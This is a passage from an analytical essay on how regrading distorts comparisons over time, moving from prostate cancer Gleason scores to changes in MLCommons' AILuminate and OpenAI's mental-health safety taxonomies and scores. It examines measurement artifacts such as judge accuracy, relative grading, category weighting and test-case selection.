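| Share who died of prostate cancer | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Share of all 1,858 men who died of prostate cancer | 16.6% | 16.6% |

Deaths at score 6 rose by 21, but the number of men with that score rose by 360, so the share who died fell by more than a fifth.

Regrading moved men both into and out of the score 6 group. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of the evidence on whether doctors should stop calling the mildest tumours cancer, reports that the referee upgraded 171 of the 454 men originally scored 6. At most 283 men therefore kept that score, and at least 531 of the 814 men in the new group had started with a different one. Since upgrades outnumbered downgrades by four to one, most of the newcomers probably came from lower scores. Regrading thus moved men with worse-looking tumours out of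 score 6 and men with milder ones into it, and both changes would tend to lower the group's death rate.

In the rows for the other scores, the share who died rose from 18.2% to 22.4%, even though the death rate at each score fell. These rows combine low and high scores, and regrading turned many of the low scores into 6s, so the group outside score 6 became much more heavily weighted towards high scores. The average score in this group went from about 5.9 to about 7.4. This is the mix effect from the thousand-prompt example.

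### How standardizing produced the false improvement

A researcher comparing patients from 1991 with patients from 2003 would probably have standardized the death rates by score, because the later patients had higher recorded scores. In Connecticut, that adjustment made an unchanged death rate appear to improve by 28%.

The numbers for score 6 show why. Suppose the researcher keeps the original mix, with 454 men at score 6, and applies the new death rate of 9.1%. The calculation gives about 41 deaths, although 53 of those men died. Using the new mix doesn't help. Applying the old rate of 11.7% to 814 men gives about 95 deaths, although only 74 of them died. The first calculation leaves out 12 real deaths and the second adds 21 that never happened. (The researchers worked with rates per person-year, so their own figures differ in detail, but the error is the same.)

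The pooled rate is correct here only because both sets of grades cover the same men. In an ordinary comparison between two decades, earlier diagnosis could inflate the pooled rate, as it did for lung cancer, and the standardized rate would still reflect the change in scoring. According to Urology Times, Albertsen advised that anyone using historical patients for comparison "should have the old slides re-read because the yardstick has changed".

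Some of the coverage was unclear about what the 28% meant. Condon (2005) wrote in the Hartford Courant article *Study Reviews Prostate Screening* that most of the apparent drop could be due to the higher scoring. In this study, the higher scoring accounted for all of it, because nothing else differed. AHRQ overstated the effect of the scoring by suggesting that the decline in prostate cancer mortality might simply be an artifact. New scores can distort a death rate that researchers have sorted or weighted by score, but they can't change how many men in Connecticut die of prostate cancer each year, so a fall in that number must have another cause.

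### The rules had stayed the same

The written Gleason system had not changed since the mid-1980s. Its next major revision came in 2005, after the referee had finished. Someone comparing the two sets of scores would have found the same written rules in force on both dates and might reasonably have checked no further.

Pathologists had changed how they applied the rules, which is often called grader drift. Albertsen attributed this partly to doctors' adoption of a spring-loaded biopsy needle, which removes much less tissue than the older methods. With so little tissue to examine, pathologists became reluctant to call anything cancer unless it looked like at least pattern 3. A tiny sample also rarely shows a second pattern, so they doubled the first and wrote down 3 + 3. Urology Times describes the doubled numbers as an artifact of the classification system, because they don't come from two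 different areas of the tumour.

When surgeons removed the whole prostate after a biopsy, the full specimen often received a higher score than the biopsy had. This may also have made pathologists more hesitant to give biopsies low scores, according to UConn Health Center's *Improvements in Prostate Cancer Survival Rates May Be Result of Classification Change* (2005).

The smaller needle samples can't directly explain the Connecticut result, because both readings used the same slides from 1990 to 1992. At most, years of working with small samples had changed what pathologists called a 3. Blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) can't explain the result either. They may have started to pick out more dangerous tumours elsewhere, but that couldn't have raised the scores of tumours already on the slides.

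None of these habits is careless. A pathologist in 1991 and another in 2003 could have consulted the same manual and defensibly graded the same slide 4 and 6, respectively. Similarly, if a safety benchmark's testers have hired new raters or switched to another AI judge, an unchanged harm taxonomy is weak evidence that the categories have stayed the same.

Reclassification could be a worse problem for AI benchmarks than for hospitals. A pathologist decides which category a man belongs to, but does not determine whether he dies. In many AI tests, the same judge assigns the category and decides whether the response was safe, so drift in the judge's standards can change the pooled rate as well as the rates within categories.

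### How much depends on one referee

A single referee pathologist re-read all the slides, and two others checked a sample of about 10%. On average, one of the two scored 0.66 points lower than the referee and the other scored 0.4 points higher.

The referee's scores were 0.85 points above the originals. If the sample was typical of the whole set, the lower-scoring checker would have raised the mean by only about 0.2 points and the higher-scoring one by about 1.25. UConn Health Center confirms that both checkers scored above the original readings, so all three pathologists agree on the direction of the difference. But the two checkers differed from each other by more than a point, which is more than the whole shift the study measured between the early 1990s and the early 2000s.

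The 28% would therefore have been different with another referee. If the apparent improvement grew in proportion to the rise in scores, the lower-scoring checker would have produced about 6% and the higher-scoring one about 41%. The relationship is unlikely to be that simple, because the result depends on which men cross which boundaries, but the range gives a sense of how uncertain the figure is. The large number of slides doesn't help much, because reading 1,858 of them gives a precise estimate of how this referee differed from the original pathologists but little information about how another referee would.

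Part of the 0.85-point gap may reflect the referee's expertise rather than drift. The original scores came from the pathologists on duty when the men had their biopsies, whereas the referee was a prostate specialist who, according to Urology Times, had worked extensively with Gleason. A specialist might have given higher scores in 1991 too. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed ordinary hospital pathologists to re-read the slides in 2003, or a specialist's scores from 1991.

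This weakens any attempt to subtract the 28% from the progress that hospitals reported over those years. Still, re-scoring the same men lowered the standardized death rate without changing anyone's outcome, whatever the reason for the new scores.

### Evidence from other countries

In *Major shifts in the treatment and prognosis of prostate cancer*, Berney, Fisher and colleagues (2007) had a panel of specialists, rather than one person, review the cases of 1,789 British patients diagnosed between 1991 and 1996. All the patients had received either hormone treatment or no immediate treatment. Scores again rose across a wide part of the scale, and the new scores predicted deaths from the disease better than the old ones. As with the newer staging rules for oesophageal cancer, the revised categories were better, but they made the old figures unsuitable for comparison.

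The panel also decided that 133 of the patients, about 7%, had never had cancer. Excluding them probably counteracts the migration effect, because men without prostate cancer don't die of it and removing them makes overall survival look worse.

Sweden's national register shows scores rising in routine practice. *Are historical studies relevant in the setting of grade migration?*, a BJU International editorial, describes a study of biopsies from 1998 to 2011. Among men with small tumours and modest PSA levels, the share with a score of 7 or more rose from 16% to 40%. Among men with advanced tumours and high PSA levels, it rose from 65% to 94%. Neither the extent of the tumour nor the PSA level depends on how a pathologist reads a slide, so grouping men by them is a bit like Feinstein's sorting of lung patients by symptoms. But the period includes the 2005 revision, which moved some tissue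 from pattern 3 to pattern 4, so these figures combine drift with a change in the rules.

The evidence for drift specifically at score 6 is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* found only four studies that met its criteria, including the Connecticut one, and rated two of the four as having a high risk of bias.

There is better evidence that the men who move up are the sicker ones, which is one of the two conditions for migration. *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System* applied the 2005 rules to 333 men who had already had surgery for intermediate- or high-risk cancer. Within five years, the cancer had spread in 8.4% of the men whose score stayed the same, 24.5% of those whose score rose by one point, 44.4% of those whose score rose by two, and none of those whose score fell. Only 57 men changed score, so the percentages are uncertain,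 but the differences are large.

The same BJU International editorial describes a comparison between decades that grade migration may have distorted. Researchers compared Swedish men diagnosed in 2005 and 2006 with men in a Scandinavian trial that began in 1989. At similar grades, the later group's risk of dying was 34% lower from any cause and 54% lower from prostate cancer, though the latter estimate was too imprecise to rule out no difference. When the researchers moved every man in the later group up one grade on a newer, five-grade version of the scale, the two groups had similar death rates.

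The editorial presents this as support for grade migration, and it probably is. But moving everyone by a full grade is a crude correction that would also hide any real benefit from better treatment, which the editorial acknowledges may explain some of the gap. Re-reading the trial's old slides alongside the newer ones, with the dates hidden, would show how much of the gap came from the scoring.

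## MLCommons: changing hazard categories in a public safety benchmark

MLCommons documented both versions of its safety benchmark, so the changes are easier to trace than the drift among pathologists. Between the 2024 trial version, v0.5, and AILuminate v1.0, its working group changed the hazard categories, prompts, judge and grading. But there is no set of cases scored under both versions, as there was with the regraded biopsies. We can therefore work out whether each change would raise or lower a score, but not the size of its effect.

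### From 13 hazards to 12

*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal et al., 2024) defined 13 hazard categories but included tests for only seven: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate. It deferred tests for the other six: specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation, and sexual content. The benchmark's 43,090 test prompts were made by inserting 725 sentence fragments into 32 templates.

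For v1.0, MLCommons merged the elections category into specialized advice, which also covers financial, medical and legal questions, and kept the other categories. This reduced the taxonomy from 13 categories to 12. The benchmark tested all 12, up from seven.

| | v0.5 | v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories defined | 13 | 12 |
| Categories tested | 7 | 12 |
| Prompts | 43,090, all public | 12,000 confidential, plus 12,000 for practice |
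| Prompts per tested category | 1,810 to 27,250 | 1,000 |
| Simulated users | Typical, malicious or vulnerable | Malicious or vulnerable, some of whom try simple tricks |
| Judge | One model, LlamaGuard | A confidential group of models |
| Basis of the overall grade | The worst category grade | The pooled rate |

Some categories kept their names but changed their contents. In v0.5, hate had subcategories for mass violence and murder. Under the v1.0 standard that Ghosh and colleagues describe, hate-motivated violence falls under violent crimes, and the hate category covers responses that demean or dehumanize people. Self-harm included dangerous challenges and hoaxes in v0.5. In v1.0, a response that calls a dangerous activity safe fails under specialized advice.

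Moving violent hate prompts into the violent-crimes category could have made both categories look worse, the reverse of stage migration. In v0.5, MLCommons's reference model gave unsafe responses to 1.3% of hate prompts and 0.5% of violent-crime prompts. If 5,000 of the hate prompts concerned violence and 0.9% of the responses to them were unsafe, moving them would raise the unsafe rate to about 1.4% for hate and about 0.7% for violent crimes.

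For v1.0, MLCommons used new prompts written by three suppliers instead of moving the old ones between categories, so the revision changed both the definitions and the test items.

The new judge may matter more than either. Vidgen and colleagues collected 560,170 responses from 13 systems, and LlamaGuard flagged 4.8% of them. Human annotators labelled 1,320 of the responses, half flagged and half not. They disagreed with 302 of the 660 flags and found 88 of the 660 unflagged responses unsafe. After weighting these results to match the full set, Vidgen and colleagues estimated that LlamaGuard was right 85.6% of the time, which they considered good enough for a trial.

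Under the same weighting, about 15% of all responses were unsafe, roughly three times the share LlamaGuard flagged. A judge that marked every response safe would also have been right about 85% of the time. The sample underrepresented the safest systems, so the true share of unsafe responses was probably lower than 15%, but LlamaGuard still seems to have missed most of them. MLCommons designed the v1.0 judge to miss as few violations as possible, accepting more false alarms. It would probably report a higher unsafe rate than LlamaGuard on the same responses.

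### How MLCommons sets a grade

In v1.0, a system's score is the percentage of its responses that the judge classifies as violating the standard, so lower is better. MLCommons divides this score by a reference score from "accessible" systems, meaning models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The reference is the worse of the scores from the two accessible systems that do best on the benchmark.

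| Grade | Violations compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Half as many or fewer |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times as many |
| Poor | 3 times as many or more |

A system earns the top grade, Excellent, if no more than 0.1% of its responses (12 of the 12,000) are violations. This threshold doesn't depend on the reference.

Suppose a system gives 156 violating responses, or 1.3%, and the two best accessible systems score 0.8% and 1.6%. The reference is 1.6%, so the system's ratio is 0.81 and its grade is Good. Then a developer releases a small model that scores 0.5%. The best two scores are now 0.5% and 0.8%, so the reference falls to 0.8%. The first system's ratio rises to 1.63 and its grade drops to Fair, although it still has the same 156 violating responses.

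Ghosh and colleagues intend the standard to rise this way as small models improve. This suits a buyer comparing a system with others available today, but it makes the grade a poor measure of one system's progress.

The published results show that one model's score can change other systems' grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists v1.0 grades for 15 systems: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, was graded Very Good, so it must have had at most half as many violations as the reference, the second-best accessible system. If another small open model had matched Gemma, the reference score would have fallen by at least half, and every system's ratio to it would have at least doubled. Both Fair systems, Ministral 8B and Mistral Large without output moderation, would have become Poor, and Gemma would have dropped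 to Good.

A system can be Good on every hazard but only Fair overall, because MLCommons picks the worse of the two reference systems separately for each hazard. In a benchmark with two equally large hazard categories, one reference system might score 1% and 3%, and the other 3% and 1%. The reference is then 3% for each hazard but 2% overall. A system that scores 4% on both hazards has a ratio of 1.33 on each, which is Good, and a ratio of 2 overall, which is Fair.

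The judge's errors also affect the ratio. Ghosh and colleagues point out that false alarms inflate the reference score as well as the tested system's score, which reduces their effect on grades. But false alarms also push grades towards Good. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. A system with a true score of 0.4% then appears to score about 1.4%, and a reference with a true score of 1% appears to score about 2%. The system's ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and its grade drops from Very Good to Good. For a system with a true score of 4%, the ratio falls from 4 to about 2.5 and the grade improves from Poor to Fair. A more accurate judge would spread the grades out again, even if the systems hadn't changed.

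Version 0.5 also graded systems against a reference, but a system's overall grade was its worst grade in any category. A system with half as many violations as the reference in 11 categories and five times as many in the twelfth would be "High risk", the bottom grade, under this rule. If the reference has a 1% violation rate in every category, the system's pooled rate is 0.875%, which is Good in v1.0. In the v0.5 results, five of the 13 systems were High risk overall but only three were High risk in every category, so a different rule could have changed the overall grades of the other two.

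### No system with two scores

MLCommons doesn't seem to have published scores for any system under both v0.5 and v1.0. It anonymized the 13 systems in the v0.5 results, but none of them could be on the v1.0 list, because all 13 were open models released by February 2024 and the open models on the v1.0 list came out later that year.

Later releases don't show how the same system would be graded under two taxonomies. In February 2025, MLCommons added v1.1, a French version with more than 24,000 prompts across 12 hazard categories. A system's English and French grades only compare its performance in the two languages. In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed 12 hazards, with v1.0 as its main safety test.

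We can't tell whether a typical system would look safer under v1.0 than under v0.5. The new judge probably makes systems look worse, replacing the worst-category rule with a pooled rate often makes them look better, and the new reference could have either effect.

MLCommons could find out by running the v1.0 judge on the responses it collected for v0.5. Outsiders can't do this because MLCommons hasn't released those responses and keeps the new judge confidential. Its rules require anyone who publishes results from a retired version to label them "obsolete". This discourages careless comparisons, and scientific papers may still report results from old versions if they also include results from the newest one.

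### How the number of categories shapes a score

Every v1.0 category has 1,000 prompts, so the pooled rate equals the average of the category rates, and a subject's weight depends on how many categories it has. If MLCommons had kept elections as a separate category with its own 1,000 prompts, advice of all kinds would have made up two of 13 categories, or 15% of the score. After the merger, it makes up one of 12, or 8%.

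Suppose a system scores 1% in each of 11 categories and 16% in specialized advice. Its overall score is 2.25%. If MLCommons split specialized advice into two categories and the system scored 16% in both, its overall score would be 3.3%. Against a reference that scores 2% in every category, the ratio would rise from 1.13 to 1.65 and the grade would fall from Good to Fair. The split would help a system that did unusually well on specialized advice.

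In the v0.5 benchmark, by contrast, hate accounted for 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts, or 63%, because the templates cycled through many protected groups. The worst-category rule kept this from distorting the overall grade, but a pooled rate would have mostly measured how systems handle hate.

AIR-Bench 2024, an academic safety benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, has 314 categories at its lowest level. It has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category, so one changed verdict moves a category's rate by more than five percentage points, compared with a tenth of a point in AILuminate. Fine categories let a developer see more precisely what went wrong, and other researchers can regroup them to match a different taxonomy. But if someone averaged all 314 with equal weight, a subject the designers divided into 20 categories would count 20 times as much as one they left whole.

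One way around this is to weight each category by how often people make such requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) tried this with AIR-Bench results for Claude 3 Haiku. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of hate prompts. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate. Multiplying each frequency by the share of prompts the model didn't refuse gives about 1 unrefused request in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate.

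Splitting a category wouldn't inflate such a total, because each half would add only its own share of requests. The figures are still rough, because benchmark prompts may be harder or easier than real requests, and a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

MLCommons may also change how it sorts failures. It currently counts an unsafe response against the category of its prompt, even when the response contains a different hazard, such as advice on committing fraud in reply to a defamation prompt. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that future versions could sort failures by the hazard in the response. Only failures would move, since a safe response contains no hazard to sort by. In this example, the results for defamation would look better and those for non-violent crimes, which include fraud, would look worse, so the change couldn't improve both.

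### When a wider definition raises the score

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has widened in two directions. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who described how the meanings of words for harm broaden over time. For example, "bullying" once meant deliberate, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It now also covers milder behaviour, such as a single unintended act (vertical creep), and new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

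Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety engineering, where a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically to include effects on people's mood and emotional wellbeing. Their evidence is statements by governments, researchers and institutes rather than counts of how people used the word "safety" each year. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing two fields, not only two dates. Still, their examples make a good case that many people now use the word more broadly than engineers traditionally did.

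Vertical widening can raise or lower a benchmark score, depending on whether the testers add milder requests or start counting milder faults. Suppose a system responds safely to 900 of 1,000 self-harm prompts. If the testers add 500 prompts about ordinary low mood and the system handles 490 of them safely, the category rate rises from 90% to 92.7%. If they instead keep the original prompts but reclassify 40 cold or dismissive responses from safe to unsafe, the rate falls to 86%. The testers could truthfully describe either change as broadening their definition of self-harm.

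The v0.5 prompts show how large the first effect can be. Each category had 720 prompts from a "typical" user with no harmful intent, and most systems answered these more safely than the other prompts. The typical user's prompts made up 40% of the self-harm category but less than 3% of the hate category. The reference model's unsafe rate for self-harm was 0.9%. If all its failures came from the vulnerable user's prompts, its rate on those was about 1.5%. Dropping the typical user, as MLCommons did for v1.0, could therefore raise the unsafe rate for self-harm by two thirds but barely change the rate for hate.

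Mild requests aren't always easy to pass, though. Under the v1.0 standard, a response to an ordinary medical question fails if it gives advice without a disclaimer, and annotators don't consider whether the advice is accurate. A system that never helps anyone build a weapon could easily do badly on these questions.

Horizontal widening adds a new hazard category. This raises the average across categories if the system scores above its existing average in the new category, and lowers it if the system scores below. Adding categories for new kinds of harm will probably lower scores at first, because developers have had less time to train against them.

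Relative grades cancel out some of this effect. If testers add prompts that neither the tested system nor the reference ever fails, both violation rates shrink by the same proportion and their ratio stays the same. But the Excellent grade has a fixed threshold. A system with 2 violations in a category of 1,000 prompts has a violation rate of 0.2%, which is too high for Excellent. If testers add 1,500 prompts that the system passes, the rate falls to 0.08% and the system is graded Excellent in that category.

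### Scores with the same name

Two reviews from 2026 suggest that readers should be even more careful when comparing different benchmarks. One of them, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026), catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks and records how each defines its metrics. Three of these benchmarks report some form of "safety score". In one, a system passes by not leaking forbidden information. In another, the score combines equally weighted measures of safety for individual users, and in the third it is a weighted measure of medical safety.

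"Refusal rate" is just as ambiguous, because a high rate is good on benchmarks with harmful prompts and bad on those with harmless ones. Solanke shows that such clashes occur in well-known benchmarks but doesn't count how often they occur across the catalogue.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Widening a hazard category is more of a problem in a pass/fail benchmark, because a missing disclaimer counts as much as instructions for a nerve agent.

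Many categories with different names may also measure much the same thing. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are and how they handle harm that depends on context. If the same is true within a single benchmark, splitting a category will often count one trait twice. But the study compared whole benchmarks, so it doesn't show that AILuminate's 12 hazards overlap.

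### Why MLCommons had to revise

Vidgen and colleagues said that nobody should use v0.5 to assess a system's safety, so keeping it unchanged would have made scores comparable over time but of little value. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the benchmark's developers had found a range of problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for v1.0.

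The old categories caused some of the problems. Vidgen and colleagues wanted each prompt to fit exactly one hazard, so they left out prompts about terrorists building chemical or nuclear weapons, although much of the danger lies in that overlap. They acknowledged that some prompts, such as violent hate speech, could still belong to two categories. New harms also keep appearing, including the mental health risks for which OpenAI later wrote its own taxonomy.

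MLCommons has since extended its benchmark in a way that keeps results comparable. Its draft Jailbreak benchmark tests how well systems resist attempts to get around their safeguards. According to MLCommons, it keeps AILuminate's hazard taxonomy and methods for judging and grading responses, adds adversarial prompts, and reports how far each system falls below its own baseline.

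## OpenAI: a new taxonomy for mental health conversations

MLCommons didn't publish scores for any system under both versions of its benchmark. OpenAI came closer in October 2025, when it introduced new categories for mental health conversations and used them to score both an older model and the new one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that ChatGPT now gave 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses in three kinds of conversation: psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with the work. The main comparison is between the versions of GPT-5 Instant released on August 15 and October 3, when it was ChatGPT's default model.

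### One taxonomy for training and scoring

OpenAI's staff defined the types of potential harm, began measuring them, and asked outside experts to review the definitions. They then retrained the model, changed the product, and measured again. As part of this process, they wrote taxonomies that describe sensitive conversations and the responses the company does and doesn't want.

OpenAI used these taxonomies to train the October model and to score it. The August model came out before the new tests existed, so its score partly reflects how well it followed rules that OpenAI may not yet have trained it on.

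The taxonomy for emotional reliance, for example, separates healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user prefers talking to AI over talking to real people. The model gives a friendly reply but also argues for human company. If the rule requires that argument, a friendly reply without it would fail. A company could adopt such a rule, train for it and get a much higher score within weeks. Users would benefit only if the rule is a good one, and the score doesn't measure that.

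OpenAI says the accompanying changes to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, made longstanding goals more explicit. The August model therefore probably had some training towards those goals.

### Three measures of the same update

OpenAI estimated the failure rate in live traffic, ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and asked clinicians to rate responses.

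| | Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| August model, automated test | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| October model, automated test | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in failures, automated test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

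The model improved on all three measures in all three areas, but the area with the largest improvement depended on the measure. Clinicians saw the largest gain in suicide and self-harm, where the automated test showed the smallest.

One reason may be that the clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5. Their figures therefore reflect every change between GPT-4o and the October model. If the August model was already better than GPT-4o, the October update accounts for only part of the improvement.

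The clinicians' figures are also hard to reconcile with the live-traffic estimates. For emotional reliance, clinicians found 58 undesired responses from the October model for every 100 from GPT-4o. The live-traffic estimate implies about 20 for every 100 from the August model. If both ratios applied to the same conversations, the August model would have given about 290 undesired responses for every 100 from GPT-4o. For psychosis and mania, the same calculation gives about 174. The August model may have been that much worse, but it's more likely that the measures differ, since the clinicians were rating deliberately difficult conversations. Their ratings support the claim that the model improved, but not the estimated 65% to 80% reduction in undesired responses.

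Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how closely any automated judge can match them. If two clinicians disagree about 26% of responses, any single verdict on those responses contradicts one of them, so the judge must disagree with each clinician at least 13% of the time on average. A difference between scores of 92% and 97% therefore means little. But this disagreement is much too small to explain a rise from 27% to 92%, unless the judge's errors heavily favoured the October model.

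### The older categories changed much less

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores for 13 categories. Its metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of responses that contain nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. Scores in the 11 existing categories changed by between −0.8 points (extremism) and +12.5 points (sexual or exploitative content). Scores in the two new categories, mental health and emotional reliance, rose by 65.3 and 46.9 points.

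OpenAI didn't publish an average across categories, but including the two new categories would make that average rise more. The average for the 11 older categories rose from 81.0% to 86.4%. With the new categories included, it rose from 74.6% to 87.8%, and those two account for about two thirds of the increase.

The addendum also lists two older self-harm categories, in which the August model scored 87.4% and 80.5%. The announcement's 77% can't be an average of the two, because it's lower than both. It must come from a different test or a different way of scoring, even though both documents came out on the same day.

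### What scoring the August model rules out

OpenAI deserves credit for also running the new tests on the August model and for marking those scores with an asterisk. If it had published only the October scores, readers would have had to compare them with whatever older figures they could find. Because OpenAI ran the same tests on both models, cases didn't move between categories from one set of scores to the other, so simple stage migration can't explain the rise from 27% to 92%.

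OpenAI hasn't published scores for both models under the definitions it used before the new taxonomies. Its standard safety tests didn't cover mental health emergencies other than suicide, so there may not have been an old test to run. But a judge could have applied the earlier Model Spec to both models' responses. If the October model had also scored much better under that version, it would be much harder to argue that the gain came from training and scoring on the same taxonomy.

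Clinicians could also have scored both models without using the taxonomy. OpenAI describes the clinicians who graded responses as independent, but they came from a network whose members also wrote ideal responses and advised on the approach. OpenAI doesn't specify whether any of the graders did that work too.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published two weeks later, provides some indirect evidence. It includes results for GPT-5 Thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before responding. The October update was for the default model, not this one. GPT-5 Thinking scored higher than the October model in seven of the 11 older categories but only 46.6% on mental health, against the October model's 94.4%. Good results on other safety tests evidently didn't carry over to mental health, which suggests that training aimed at mental health produced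 much of the October score.

### Building a test from earlier failures

OpenAI built the new tests around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it biases comparisons between old and new models against the old ones.

Suppose two models each fail 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, and 50 of those failures overlap. If someone builds a test from the first model's 100 failures, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%, although they're equally safe. The test includes the 50 conversations that only the first model failed but leaves out the 50 that only the second model failed.

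Chance adds to the problem, because a model can respond differently to the same conversation each time. Some conversations will end up in the test because the model happened to give a bad response that it wouldn't usually give. When the testers run the test again, the same model's score rises. Cases picked for an extreme result tend to look more ordinary the next time, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

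OpenAI doesn't identify the models whose failures it used. The August model was the default until October 3, so it was probably one of them. A test made only of its own recorded failures would have given it 0%, but it scored 27%, which suggests that it generated new responses or that some of the failures came from other models. According to OpenAI, the conversations are typically very long and already contain undesired responses from past models. If the August model or a similar one wrote those responses, the August model may have been more likely than a newer model to continue in the same way.

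The 11 older tests aren't a clean control for this effect. OpenAI built them around failures too, but probably the failures of models released before August, and that selection would have favoured both versions of GPT-5.

But selection can't easily explain the whole gain, because two models released after OpenAI built the tests scored below the October model on both mental health and emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored only 68.4% and 78.5%, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% and 94.5%.

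The October model probably did respond better by OpenAI's standards, but selection probably exaggerated the gap. Outsiders can't tell by how much without seeing the conversations. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the GPT-5.1 card gives "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests cover beyond the names of the categories.

### How a wider detector can lower the failure rate

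The headline figure of 65% to 80% comes from live traffic, so selecting test cases by past failure doesn't affect it. But to calculate a failure rate, OpenAI first has to find the relevant conversations, which are rare. It estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

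Suppose a detector finds 1,000 messages with signs of a serious emergency among 10 million, and the model responded badly to 200 of them, or 20%. OpenAI then widens the detector to include 2,600 milder messages from people who are anxious or confused. The model had responded badly to 52 of those, or 2%.

| | Original detector | Wider detector |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| Bad responses among them | 200 | 252 |
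| Failure rate | 20% | 7% |
| Share of all messages flagged | 0.010% | 0.036% |

The failure rate falls by 65% although the model hasn't changed, and the number of known failures rises. The detector only has to flag 26 more messages in every 100,000 to produce this effect.

The wider detector can cause stage migration in the strict sense, as better lung scans did. If the model responds badly to fewer than 2% of the messages that the original detector left unflagged, moving the milder cases out also lowers that group's rate of bad responses.

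There is no evidence that OpenAI widened its detector between August and October. If OpenAI used the same detector with the same settings on both dates, a change in the detector can't explain the improvement, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. OpenAI had also started routing some sensitive conversations to safer models, which could change the mix of cases each model handles.

OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the dangerous conversations. It said its estimates of how common these conversations are might "change materially" as it refined its taxonomies and methods and as users' behaviour changed. It warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones".

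By July 2026, OpenAI had a better method. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write new final responses for a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, then used an automated judge to label them. It estimated that mental health violations would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of all responses. Both models responded to the same kind of traffic, and the denominator included every sampled conversation, so the result didn't depend on a detector to identify sensitive ones. The judge can still make mistakes, especially with violations this rare. OpenAI also tested many categories using a fairly loose threshold for statistical significance, without correcting for the number of tests.

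### The same models with new scores

OpenAI's warning about comparability proved correct within 16 days. Its cards give later scores for several models that differ widely from the earlier ones.

| Model and test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant (August), emotional reliance | 50.7% (October 2025) | 68.8% (November 2025) |
| GPT-5.5, mental health | 98.1% (April 2026) | 82.0% (July 2026) |
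| GPT-5.5, emotional reliance | 98.1% (April 2026) | 91.5% (July 2026) |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, self-harm | 92.4% (May 2026) | 81.6% (August 2026) |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, self-harm | 91.3% (May 2026) | 83.9% (August 2026) |

The August model's score for emotional reliance rose by 18.1 points between the October and November cards, more than any of the 11 older categories had gained from the October update. The October model's lead over the August model shrank from 46.9 points to 29.8. OpenAI gave no reason for the change, though it had said in October that the new tests might evolve. In both cards, the October model failed about 95% less often than the August model, so the conclusion that it did much better still holds.

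One of the smaller gains disappeared. In October, the new model scored 5.9 points higher than the August model on the test for self-harm intent, but in November both scored 89.3%.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December, then replaced two self-harm categories with one. GPT-5.1 Thinking had scored 95.8% and 95.0% on the separate tests but scored 93.7% on the combined one. Pooling two groups of cases can't produce a score lower than both of the original scores, so the model's version, the cases or the judging must also have changed, or the score varied between runs.

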